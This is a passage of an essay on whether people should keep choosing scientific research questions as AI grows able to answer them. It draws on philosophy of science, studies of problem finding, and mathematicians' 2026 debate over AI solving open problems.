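Heidari and Mohseni use an analogy with elections to argue that choices involving values require deliberation. Even if an AI system could predict an election result with certainty, its prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They argue that decisions about which questions science should pursue get their authority in the same way.

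Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, reach a similar conclusion in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the values behind research change. Scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder or genetics from the standpoint of eugenics. An AI system that reflected the values of an earlier period might have kept proposing such research. Botvinick and Gershman would align AI with the views people hold now, but would not let it govern how those views develop.

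Deliberating lets people hear one another's reasons and go back to them later if the decision turns out badly. A forecast gives them a decision without that discussion, even if the forecaster is good enough to predict the changes too.

The election analogy is limited because a vote determines who is elected but not whether a line of research will work, and people are often mistaken about the latter. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One has a 20 percent chance of preventing the deaths of 50,000 small children, and the other has a 40 percent chance of preventing the deaths of 30,000 people over 80. The expected numbers of deaths prevented are 10,000 and 12,000. If a child's death counts for more than 1.2 times as much as an old person's, the funder should choose the first project, and otherwise the second. An AI system might estimate the chances of success far better than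 any committee, and it would be foolish to settle them by a vote, but the analogy does support human authority over how much each death counts.

In practice the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate. Heidari and Mohseni note that even a choice of method can involve values, for example when researchers decide how much evidence is enough if a mistake would have serious consequences.

Kitcher supports Heidari and Mohseni's case less than they suggest. They cite him for the view that deliberation among the people affected settles what is significant, but the deliberation in his ideal, well-ordered science, is imaginary. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, distinguishes ideals that consist of a procedure, such as democracy, where people have to hold the election to find out who should govern, from ideals that consist of an answer. Well-ordered science is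 of the second kind, so research meets the ideal if it matches what the imaginary representatives would choose, however the match comes about. Kitcher wrote in 2001 that a real population-wide discussion of this kind would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea". Magnus suggests that a benevolent central office might come closest to the ideal, and a perfect AI forecaster would presumably do just as well. Heidari and Mohseni therefore need their own argument about self-government to justify insisting that people really deliberate.

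Larroulet Philippi's main criticism of Kitcher gives some unexpected support to the view that people should choose the questions. Kitcher's imaginary representatives would speak for everyone, including people not yet born, and would have to draw up an entire research programme instead of picking from a short list. Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can know what they would decide. If so, nobody could check an AI system's claim to have predicted their decision. There would be no actual result to compare it with, as there is with an election forecast.

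### What people may hand over

Heidari and Mohseni use their argument to propose a test for delegating research tasks. AI should take on a task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. They argue that judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean must stay with accountable people. The institutions and communities that research affects should set its goals and priorities, and researchers should choose questions within those goals and priorities.

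Under this test, AI may look for errors, replicate published results, check proofs, suggest questions, aggregate the public's preferences and draft entire research agendas. People may also delegate many routine choices to it. But they must set the standards for judging its proposals, be able to give reasons for the ones they adopt, and do any overriding openly. Heidari and Mohseni ask that a named person answer for each decision, rather than trying to police how it was reached, because nobody can observe whether a person really chose a question that an AI system had ranked first.

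Their own paper shows how hard it can be to separate proposing from choosing. In a statement on their use of AI, Heidari reports that Claude suggested wording for the test, which she adopted with minor changes. Claude also identified four of the main objections and recommended building the framework on a single principle, though Heidari describes that decision as her own. This is acceptable by the paper's standards because she and Mohseni can defend the result and answer for it.

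Branas and Levine (2026) set a stricter standard in *AI and authorship*. They would let AI generate hypotheses, find gaps in the literature and help design studies, but want people to originate the research question and make the final judgement of the evidence. In their view, a person who only gives final approval to a process that machines largely direct does not control it. A researcher who picks the best of ten questions from an AI system's list, and can explain why it is the best, would meet Heidari and Mohseni's standard but not Branas and Levine's.

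The stricter line is hard to apply, because someone who has found a gap in the literature has nearly stated a question. It also rests partly on what AI cannot yet do. Branas and Levine worry that science would become increasingly derivative if machines supplied its questions, because machines recycle the material they learned from. Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas are more alike than human papers gives this worry some support, but a better system might produce more varied ideas. Heidari and Mohseni treat such evidence only as a reason for caution at present. Branas and Levine's other reason, that somebody must take responsibility for the work, is less likely to go out of date.

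### The cost in lives

King argues that science must become much more productive to deal with problems such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. If King is right, keeping people in charge could lead to more deaths. For example, if a treatment would save 1,000 people a week, delaying it three months for a consultation would lead to about 13,000 deaths.

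Most of Heidari and Mohseni's reply concerns understanding. Doctors can use a treatment that has succeeded in trials before anyone knows why it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. In an emergency, AI could carry out and interpret the research without people following it, but only if the stakes were exceptional and the people affected or their representatives agreed through a democratic process. Researchers would also have to disclose the arrangement and give the results priority for later study. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding new ones.

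They make no such exception for the choice of questions, which stays with people even in an emergency. This need not cause much delay, since people can adopt an AI system's plan as soon as they see it is better than their own. The drawback is that they may turn down a better plan or be slow to recognise it.

Eric Schulz and several co-authors, who also contributed to the article by Binz and colleagues, think this sacrifice is unnecessary. If an AI system has proved very good at choosing fruitful topics, they see no reason to stop it working on what it finds interesting, as long as it stays within ethical and legal guidelines. Such a record would be good evidence of the system's ability but weaker evidence that it serves everyone's purposes, because a topic can be fruitful for the people who pay for research and of little use to anyone else.

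### The people whom committees leave out

The same complaint applies to the people who choose now. Funders and scientists make most of the decisions, and the public has little say. Kitcher's main example is medical research. A few rich countries do most of it, and they concentrate on their own citizens' diseases. He proposes funding research on equally tractable diseases in proportion to the suffering and death they cause. In 2013 he wrote that many diseases of the world's poor received a hundredth or less of the share that rule would give them. An AI system that gave equal weight to everyone's needs might easily do better, and letting it choose would take little power from the public.

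Heidari and Mohseni accept that current practice falls short, and they welcome AI that makes it more responsive. They conclude that more people should take part in deciding. Kitcher suggests that researchers survey what science could achieve and what people around the world need, and that a representative group, well informed about both, try to balance the two. AI could do much of the surveying and leave the balancing to the group.

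This is a good reply if someone sets up such groups. Otherwise the choice is between an unrepresentative committee and an AI system that takes more people into account. People can at least question a committee's members and press for their replacement, but a farmer in a country too poor to fund research has no such influence over a panel in Washington, and future generations have no influence over anyone. A committee would have to guess at these groups' interests, just as an AI system would. Heidari and Mohseni's argument is therefore stronger when a community chooses research for itself than when it chooses on behalf of others.

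The AI system would have its own problem of representation, however, because somebody has to decide whose preferences it counts and how it weighs them. Heidari and Mohseni warn that if a few companies supply the systems that science depends on, the companies' design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others, so they recommend publicly governed or open models.

### AI systems as members of the scientific community

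Another objection is that the scientific community need not consist only of people. Its membership has changed before. Kitcher recalls that the Royal Society at first excluded tradesmen, for fear that their interests might corrupt the research, and did not admit its first female fellows until 1945. If AI systems can propose, explain and criticise scientific claims, one might think they too should have a say in what to study.

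Heidari and Mohseni reply that, at present, AI systems do not answer to professional norms and have no reputation to lose. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, describe a practical consequence for rules on research misconduct, which distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate or reckless ones. Since an AI system has no moral agency, one could classify any error it makes as an honest mistake, and the rules would not apply.

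Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that communities decide whom to hold responsible and might one day include AI. Even then, an AI system's understanding would not be human understanding, which is what Heidari and Mohseni want science to provide. But they concede that the wider community would have to decide how to share the choice of questions with such systems. Their conclusion is meant to hold however capable AI becomes, as long as it cannot be held responsible in the way that people can.

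Botvinick and Gershman would not make this concession. They think that holding AI systems accountable would mean recognising them as persons, with undesirable consequences far beyond science. For example, an AI scientist might say that it would rather study some other problem. These consequences are a reason not to build or recognise such systems, but they do not show that the systems would have no claim to a say if they existed.

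### Choosing without being able to judge

The strongest objection to this view is that a right to choose has little value if the chooser cannot tell a good question from a poor one. A patient's right to refuse an operation is valuable largely because patients can understand what the operation is for and what might go wrong. Without that understanding, they can only follow the surgeon's advice or ignore it.

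Suppose an AI system gives a funding panel ten proposals, five of them good, and the panel cannot tell which. Its choice has a 50 percent chance of being good, the same as a random pick. The panel has the authority to choose, but whoever controls the list has more influence over the research. If the AI system also ranks the proposals, the panel has no reason to choose any but the first. The French pupils who could barely tell good questions from bad ones would be in much the same position.

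Heidari and Mohseni's safeguards are less effective in this situation. A researcher must be able to give reasons for pursuing a question, but an AI system can supply those reasons along with the question. The authority to reject a proposal is useful only if the person who holds it can judge which proposals to reject. They also value human choice as an independent check on AI, but a panel is not independent if everything it knows about the proposals came from the system that wrote them. Kitcher's ideal has a similar weakness, because his representatives rely on experts to correct their mistakes and tell them what research could achieve. If the experts have lost their judgement or never acquired it, the representatives will have to learn these things from an AI system.

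One reply is that people do not need expertise to know what they care about. The funder choosing between the children and the people over 80 can decide how much each death counts without knowing any biology. This preserves human authority over the broad aims of research, but most research questions are only indirectly connected to those aims. Someone deciding whether to study syphilis and the seasons had to see how the answer might lead to a cause, and then to a treatment. When Riemann asked where the zeros of the zeta function are, only a person with considerable mathematical judgement could have seen why the question mattered.

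Heidari and Mohseni accept that authority requires ability. Their test requires the community to keep its skills, and they want young researchers to practise these skills, including choosing questions, without AI until they are competent. Their argument for human authority therefore depends on people remaining able to choose well enough, though not on their choosing better than machines. Whether this practice would be enough depends on how people learn to judge a question, and in particular on whether they can learn this without spending years trying to answer questions themselves.

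## Whether finding problems can be separated from solving them

Kelly and Levitt expect questions to become the scarce human contribution as machines do the answering. This requires that scientists can stay good at finding problems without solving them. If the skill instead develops through solving problems, leaving that work to machines will erode it. It is fairly easy to show that solving problems is not enough to make someone good at finding them, but there is much less evidence for the stronger claim that people can be good at finding problems without solving them.

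Psychologists were already arguing in the 1980s about whether finding problems can be separated from solving them. Herbert Simon, whose computer program BACON rediscovered scientific laws from data, regarded finding a problem as ordinary problem solving. For example, he saw designing a research programme as the problem the biochemist Hans Krebs had to solve when he took up a new academic post. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi disagreed in a 1988 article, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014). BACON's programmers had given it data they already knew contained regularities. A bright high-school student could find the same laws in the same data, he wrote, but nobody would call the student creative. He added that students enter graduate school with 17 years of training in solving problems, yet few ever isolate an important new problem for a thesis.

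If Csikszentmihalyi is right about graduate students, solving problems does not by itself teach people to find them. But the few who succeed at finding problems have had the same 17 years of training, and might not have succeeded without it.

### Thirty-one art students

Csikszentmihalyi's view came from the founding study of problem finding, which he and Jacob Getzels carried out at a Chicago art school in the 1960s and published in 1971. They observed 31 male third- and fourth-year students each make a still-life drawing. Each student chose from 27 objects, arranged his choices on a second table, and drew until he thought he had finished.

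Before each student began drawing, an observer recorded how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were, and how closely he explored them, for instance by feeling their weight or looking through a prism. While he drew, the observer noted whether he switched materials or rearranged the objects, and how far the picture departed from the arrangement. Photographs taken every six minutes showed when the drawing's final structure first appeared. Five well-known artists and critics, who did not know the students' identities, then rated the drawings. The table gives the correlations between the students' behaviour and these ratings.

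| Behaviour | Originality | Overall aesthetic value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects handled | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Unusualness of the objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Exploration of the objects | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| **All behaviour before drawing** | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Share of time before the final structure appeared | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Changes of materials or arrangement | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
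| Departures from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **All behaviour while drawing** | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before drawing made more original drawings, but not clearly better-made ones, since the correlation of 0.28 with craftsmanship could be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence that finding a problem differs from the technical skill of carrying out a solution, but it is not very precise. With 31 students, the true correlation with originality could plausibly lie between about 0.23 and 0.75, and the judges agreed only modestly.

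Csikszentmihalyi later described a clearer pattern than these figures show. In the introduction to the 2014 collection, he recalls that the experts gave lower ratings to drawings whose final form was recognisable from the first strokes than to drawings that changed completely along the way. The closest measure in the original paper, the share of time before the final structure appeared, had almost no relation to originality or overall value.

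The figures also show that finding is hard to separate from solving. Departing from the arrangement had the strongest correlation with originality of any behaviour, and students did that while drawing. Students who explored the objects more closely beforehand also tended to depart further from the arrangement (a correlation of 0.56). A student who arranged the objects and left the drawing to somebody else might therefore have missed some of his best ideas.

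Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the 31 students five years after graduation. The students who had explored most were far more successful, by measures such as gallery shows and sales, and eight of the eleven who had explored least had left art altogether. Sawyer does not say how many of the others had left.

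A further follow-up, 18 years after graduation, covered students from the wider project, which had included women. Some of the most promising were by then working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. The women had outscored the men on creativity tests at art school, but none was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that individual ability could not explain creative success without also considering the traditions and community around the artist.

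He and Getzels left open whether their main result would hold in mathematics or the sciences. A still life has no wrong answer, and nobody can have solved it already. But a scientist who explores widely may still settle on a question that can't be answered, or that another field answered years ago.

The choice of participants matters even more here, because every student had got through at least three highly competitive years of art school and so had practised drawing intensively. The study shows that practised artists differ in how they find problems, but not whether someone who has never learned to draw could find a good one.

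### What the tests measure

Later researchers extended the idea to other fields, with mixed results. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) combined 40 studies with a total of 6,649 participants, from children to adults. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. At 0.22, differences in one account for about 5 percent of the differences in the other.

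Ahmed Abdulla's doctoral dissertation, *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, 2016), gives the details behind this average. The correlation was only 0.16 for problem-finding tasks in science and mathematics, compared with 0.36 in writing. One large sample contributed an implausible correlation of 0.99, and without it the overall average drops to about 0.20. Forty of the 196 correlations came from one study, and a statistical test suggested that small studies with weak results might be missing. Individual results also varied widely, and Bouchard and Drauden, using a method similar to the one from the art school, found correlations from −0.45 to 0.65.

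Part of the reason is that researchers measured problem finding in very different ways. Some asked people to restate a vague problem in as many ways as they could. Others asked people to formulate hypotheses, or to complete part of a visual-puzzle intelligence test and then invent a new puzzle for it.

Another common method is to ask for a list of problems. Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021), in *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, asked 90 sixth-graders to list problems they had, or could imagine having, with their friends, and told them that the more they listed, the better. The pupils' scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 with their scores for listing uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, but at only 0.14 to 0.31 with their scores for saying what abstract shapes might represent. The problem test therefore seems to measure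 partly how readily a child can produce a list. No pupil had to decide which problem was worth solving, although that choice is a large part of question formulation in science.

The meta-analysis mostly compares problem finding with creativity rather than with the ability to solve problems. But some of the studies measured creativity with problem-solving tasks that called for original ideas, and in those studies the average correlation with problem finding was also about 0.20. This looks like evidence that finding and solving are largely separate skills, which would support the scarcity argument.

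However, a low correlation can reflect unreliable tests. If each of two tests has a reliability of 0.5, meaning half of the variation in its scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 between the skills will appear as 0.2.

The correlation would also be low if people needed to be good at solving problems in order to find them, but most good solvers never learned to find them. If 80 of 100 people are good solvers, and the only good finders are 15 of those 80, the correlation between the two abilities is only 0.21, because 65 people can solve problems but not find them. A correlation of about 0.2 might therefore appear even if scientists who stopped solving problems would lose the ability to find them.

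According to Abdulla, the psychologist Arlin proposed in the 1970s that everyone who succeeds at problem finding has already mastered formal problem solving, but that many people who master solving never reach this further stage. Arlin's own data supported this, but three other researchers who repeated the study found no relationship between the two. In a dissertation, Abdulla also counts it as evidence against Arlin that problem finding and creativity were more closely related in children than in adults. But a closer relationship between the two does not show that children are as good as adults at finding problems.

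### Whether experience helps

A more direct approach is to compare people with different amounts of problem-solving experience. If people learn to ask good questions by solving problems, those with more experience should ask better ones.

Psychologists tested something close to this with 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences. The students proposed solutions to problems from their own fields, and the researchers scored the proposals for several creative skills, including how well the students had defined the problem. Scores differed between fields, but students with more experience did no better than those with less.

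This counts against the idea that each further year of research makes people better at defining problems. But even the least experienced of these students had spent many years solving problems at school and university, so the study compared people with a lot of practice to people with slightly more. The researchers also chose the problems, so the students had to define a problem but didn't have to notice one or decide that it deserved attention.

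Comparisons across a wider range of experience produce different results. *The Roles of a Secondary Data Analytics Tool and Experience*, a plan for a study of how clinical researchers generate hypotheses, summarises earlier experiments in which medical students and more experienced clinicians diagnosed cases. The experienced clinicians drew on their knowledge of the underlying condition, while the novices relied on surface features of the patient information. These experiments are about hypotheses rather than questions, since a diagnosis answers a question that somebody else has raised. But the same knowledge should also help clinicians notice problems, because a symptom is only surprising to someone who knows what the disease normally does.

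Beginners can also find it hard to revise a question. In *Teaching design thinking as a tool to address complex public health challenges*, teams of public health students gathered information about a health problem before defining it. Several teams kept their original idea of the problem regardless of what they had learned, which limited the solutions they proposed. The study did not compare the students with experienced professionals, who may be just as reluctant to change their idea of a problem.

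Evidence about working scientists is scarcer. Abdulla describes a 1994 study by Rostan of 80 male artists and scientists. Within each profession, Rostan compared people whose work had won critical acclaim with people who were merely competent. Both groups were experienced solvers, but the acclaimed group devoted a larger share of their time and exploratory behaviour to finding a problem. This suggests that finding problems takes more than the ability to solve a profession's ordinary problems, which the competent group presumably had. But acclaim might also give people the confidence to explore.

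In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported on her interviews with American Nobel laureates. More than half of those who had done their prize-winning research in the United States had worked under an older laureate. They thought these mentors had taught them less factual knowledge than standards of work, including a sense of which problems were important. This suggests that people can pass on research taste, although eminent scientists also attract students who already have it. But the laureates learned it while doing research alongside their mentors, so their careers cannot show whether they could have learned it just by discussing problems.

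### Why understanding might require solving

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), an essay on Terence Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that people who lack a crucial piece of understanding cannot work out what they need to know, which is a reason to expect that asking questions cannot be separated from answering them. For instance, when non-mathematicians ask mathematicians a question, it is unlikely to be the one whose answer would help them most. This is why applied mathematics often requires close collaboration instead of an exchange of questions and answers.

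Cohn also argues that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, whether from a book, a video or a personal tutor. People have to investigate, question and reconstruct ideas for themselves, which is why mathematics courses set exercises and doctoral students write dissertations. If both points are right, people who only receive answers from machines will gradually become unable to ask for the right ones.

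If a mathematician can help an engineer find the right question, an AI system might do the same by asking what the engineer is trying to achieve. The engineer would then get a better question without having the mathematician's understanding. But the AI system would have done much of the formulating, so this would hardly show that people can keep supplying the questions by themselves.

Cohn's account of understanding leaves some room for separating finding problems from solving them, because the active work it requires need not produce a new result. A student who reconstructs a machine's proof is investigating and questioning it, much as earlier students did with proofs by Gauss. Even if machines solved every open problem, people could in principle still gain understanding by working through the solutions. But Cohn, like Tao, finds many AI-generated proofs hard to follow, and in Cohn's view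 just reading a clear one would not be enough to understand it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, explained why the necessary understanding might be hard to hand over. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he took up a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, which is that people who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve, while people who don't know cannot expect to find it. Polanyi replied that scientists can sense that scattered facts are connected before they can say how, and that seeing a good problem means having this sense of something hidden. His example was the followers of Copernicus, who insisted for well over a century before Newton that the Earth really moves. They were confident that there was more to discover, though they could not have said what would follow from this.

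Polanyi argued that recognising a problem that is both solvable and worth solving is a kind of discovery, and that it depends on knowledge nobody can fully put into words. He describes the experience convincingly but offers no test of it. Scientists also have strong intuitions about hidden connections that turn out not to exist, and histories of science mention those less often.

Solving problems is one way to learn which of these feelings to trust. A scientist who pursues ten hunches finds out which ones led somewhere, and may choose the next one better. This could favour either side of the argument. If an AI system could pursue the hunches, a young scientist might see the results of a hundred in the time it used to take to pursue one, and might learn how to choose problems sooner than any earlier generation did. But the scientist would learn little from the results without understanding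 why some hunches failed, and a report from an AI system may not convey that. It can also take decades to find out whether a question was fruitful, however quickly a machine answers it.

### When one person asks and another answers

Many famous problems in mathematics were solved by someone other than the person who posed them, which seems to be good evidence that asking and answering can be separated. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a suitably scaled square grid give somewhat more than n such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more than the grid does, and that for any fixed number ε above zero, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, nearly 30 years after Erdős died.

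Erdős guessed wrong and had no part in the answer, but his question occupied mathematicians for 80 years. *Teaching design thinking as a tool to address complex public health challenges* quotes a similar point about physics from Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote that Galileo formulated the problem of determining the speed of light but did not solve it.

These cases show that the person who asks a question need not be the one who answers it, but not that the asker could have done without experience of solving problems. Erdős was a prolific problem solver who published about 1,500 papers, and he had worked on this problem himself. In the paper that raised it, he proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times n^(3/2), and he used number theory to work out how many pairs the grid gives. His conjecture concerned the gap between these two results, which he could see only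 because he had proved both. Galileo had also proposed measuring the speed of light with two lanterns, and Riemann had tried to prove his own hypothesis.

In another example, from his own career, Cohn mentions that Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal for solving a problem he had tried to solve for many years. The problem was how to pack spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that a function with certain properties would settle it, and had conjectured that such a function exists. Viazovska found one, so the precise question she answered came from an earlier, incomplete attempt at a solution.

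The four-colour problem is a better case for separation. In 1852 Francis Guthrie, who had recently studied mathematics in London, was colouring a map of the counties of England. He noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties distinct, and wondered whether this was true of every map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, using a computer, that it is. Guthrie had no record of research, but he could notice the question because seeing it required almost no theory. He did not establish it as a problem by himself, though. His brother took it to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who recognised that it was interesting and told his colleagues. Guthrie had also attempted a proof, which did not satisfy him.

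Such histories don't show that solving problems is necessary for finding them. Until recently, almost the only way to become a mathematician was to spend years solving problems, so nearly everyone who posed an important question had done so, and this would be true even if those years contributed nothing to the ability to ask. Testing whether they contribute would require people who had learned a field thoroughly without solving its problems, and such people hardly existed before machines could do the solving.

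### How much separation the evidence allows

The case for separation is strongest for experienced people. Among trained artists and professional scientists, finding problems seems to be an additional ability that many good solvers lack, and someone who has it can pose a question and leave the answer to others. A mathematician like Erdős could probably have handed over much of the proving and still asked good questions for years. How long this would have lasted is unknown, but the pilots in the 1971 experiment became worse at recognising abnormal situations after only four months without flying.

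There is no comparable evidence about people who are still learning. None of these studies found good problem finders who had never practised solving, but none examined a group likely to include them. Cohn's argument makes it likely that beginners need to struggle with problems of some kind, but it does not require that the problems be open or that beginners solve them before a machine does.

The four acts of question formulation probably differ in how far they can be separated from solving problems. An outsider can sometimes notice a good question, as Guthrie did with his map, and patients can notice things about a disease that their doctors have missed. Stating the question precisely usually takes more knowledge of the field. So does choosing it over others, because that requires judging whether an answer is within reach and what would follow from it. If people stopped solving problems,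 they would probably still notice puzzles but find it harder to tell which were worth a research programme.

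## Whether cheap answers use up good questions

Scientists rarely invent a research question from nothing. Most choose an open problem that their field already considers worthwhile, or come across one while working on another. A field could therefore run short of good questions even if its members remained as good at asking them as ever. Terence Tao thinks this may happen in mathematics. In a Mastodon thread on September 8, 2026, Tao (2026) compared using AI to solve good open problems to mining a nonrenewable resource.

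### How a field could run short

Tao argues that mathematics could run short of good problems even though it has infinitely many problems, just as a country surrounded by ocean can be short of drinking water. Anyone can pose an open problem, for instance by asking for the digit of pi in position 10^(10^10), but the answer would probably reveal nothing about any other question. Other problems are poor because they are so easy, or so far beyond known techniques, that a mathematician would learn nothing by trying them.

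To find fruitful problems, researchers in a field need a shared sense of which problems are easy, hard or hopeless. Mathematicians develop this sense largely through their own successes and failures. Suppose a standard method solves one problem in an afternoon but has failed on a similar one for thirty years. The contrast suggests that the second problem needs a new idea, and asking how the two differ may be a good way to start looking for it. If an AI system solves both overnight with proofs that nobody can follow, mathematicians no longer see that contrast.

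AI still cannot solve some problems, but mathematicians cannot tell which ones. In a later post in the thread, Tao (2026) gives two reasons. The technology changes quickly, and AI companies do not disclose which problems their systems failed to solve or how they reached the solutions they announce. An announcement of 50 solved problems would be much more informative if the company added that it had tried 500.

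Chemistry offers some evidence that records of failure are useful. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model partly on chemists' unpublished failed attempts to make new compounds. The model was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a certain type of new compound. If AI companies published their failures, mathematicians could recover some of the map that Tao fears they are losing, though a list of failures would go out of date with each new model.

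Finally, Tao argues that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. He gives no example, but a dispute from the same week fits his description. According to *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced a result he had found with Levent Alpöge about the equations for a frictionless fluid, and accused OpenAI of misconduct. The next day, OpenAI announced a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

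Tao concludes that "the identification of a promising problem" is now the scarce and precious resource. Kelly and Levitt would agree, but they expect scarcity to reward people who ask good questions. Tao points out that scarcity also gives those people a reason to keep their questions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. If a mathematician keeps a promising problem secret, the rest of the field can't benefit from it.

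### Whether mathematicians are hiding their questions

Suppose a mathematician working in private has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem. Discussing it openly would bring in suggestions and raise the chance to 50 percent, unless somebody else hears about it and solves it first. If the mathematician cares only about being first, discussing it openly is better as long as the risk of being beaten is below 40 percent. That risk used to be small, because a rival who heard the idea still had to spend months or years on the proof. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, suspects that this effort allowed mathematicians to be so generous with their ideas.

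Auffinger also reports early signs of change in how mathematicians share their work. Some colleagues say they will no longer post on arXiv, the public archive where mathematicians share papers before publication. Trainees have posted rushed papers for fear that others would quickly carry out strategies already outlined in earlier work. Auffinger now advises students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress.

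These are one mathematician's impressions over a few weeks, and they don't all support the same conclusion. A student who rushes out a paper may lower its quality, but the question becomes public sooner. Other mathematicians have responded by sharing more. Colbrook (2026), in *AIM*, announced a public collection of open problems in applied mathematics, with a precise statement, motivation and references for each. Anyone can post a proposed solution there, and Colbrook hopes that students and early-career researchers in particular will use it to learn to ask good questions.

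Whether openness survives may depend on how mathematicians give credit. Auffinger's example is the Human Genome Project, whose Bermuda Principles called for the rapid public release of DNA sequences in a field with strong incentives for secrecy. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to secure recognition for the people who had produced the data. A similar rule for mathematics might give formal credit to whoever first posed a problem or outlined an approach. It would be harder to apply, because two people can easily have the same idea for a theorem, whereas a DNA sequence comes from a particular laboratory.

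### Asking for more than an answer

Tao has proposed that mathematicians label some open problems "analysis-required". The solver of such a problem would have to provide both a proof and an analysis of it that other people could learn from. Three days before the thread, Tao (2026) had similarly suggested that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions.

The label would most directly address the loss of the difficulty map. An analysis could explain why the usual methods fail, which step overcomes the obstacle, and which neighbouring problems remain out of reach. Mathematicians could then use the solution to find their next question. The label would do less about rumours, because a company that wants a headline can still solve a labelled problem and leave the analysis to others. A label also cannot reopen a problem once its proof is public.

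Somebody would also have to judge the analyses, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that an explanation is illuminating. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to define a "motivated explanation" more firmly and to give new and compelling ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. Such credit might work better than the label alone, because it gives people a reason to explain a solution that a machine has already found. But AI systems may learn to write such explanations too, which would help keep up the supply of good questions but leave less of the credit for people.

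### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, three days after Tao's thread, 25 Fields Medallists published a joint declaration. Tao, who signed it, posted it under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medallists hold that solving problems is only a means to understanding and a rough indicator of it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions, this may not happen. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

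The medallists also apply the deskilling argument to a whole field, connecting the supply of problems with the training of people. Supervisors often choose a student's problem for the skills it will develop, and in many professions years of such work have taught people to formulate new questions as well as to produce results. If a system delivers the results directly, people can get them without learning to formulate questions.

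The declaration drew over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The signatures show how many people share the worry, but the declaration contains no measurements, and its claim about fertile ground is a prediction.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the two responses and expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, too many for one person to absorb fully, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Building on machine-checked proofs would extend this practice. If famous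 problems turn out to be easy for machines, Nguyen would consider that a discovery in itself and a reason to look for new directions.

Nguyen compares such problems with finding a ship's longitude, which was once a major scientific challenge and which satellite navigation now does for anyone. The comparison suits problems whose answers people need, since a navigator wants to know where the ship is and loses nothing when a machine works it out. But mathematicians wanted a famous conjecture settled partly because they expected to learn something else while working on it, and Nguyen does not explain how they would find new horizons without that work.

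The other response comes from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds their declaration unsatisfying. Universities and journals spent decades rewarding mathematicians for how many results they produced. Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing results, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for different rewards. Tao had proposed such changes in August, suggesting less credit for being first to a proof.

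Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects to treating understanding as the only proper aim of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others value understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers counts himself in the second group and does not want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. He has contacts at OpenAI and early access to some of its models, but says the company has never paid him.

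This disagreement barely affects Tao's argument about the supply of problems, because a mathematician who loves solving problems has at least as much reason as anyone to worry about running out of them.

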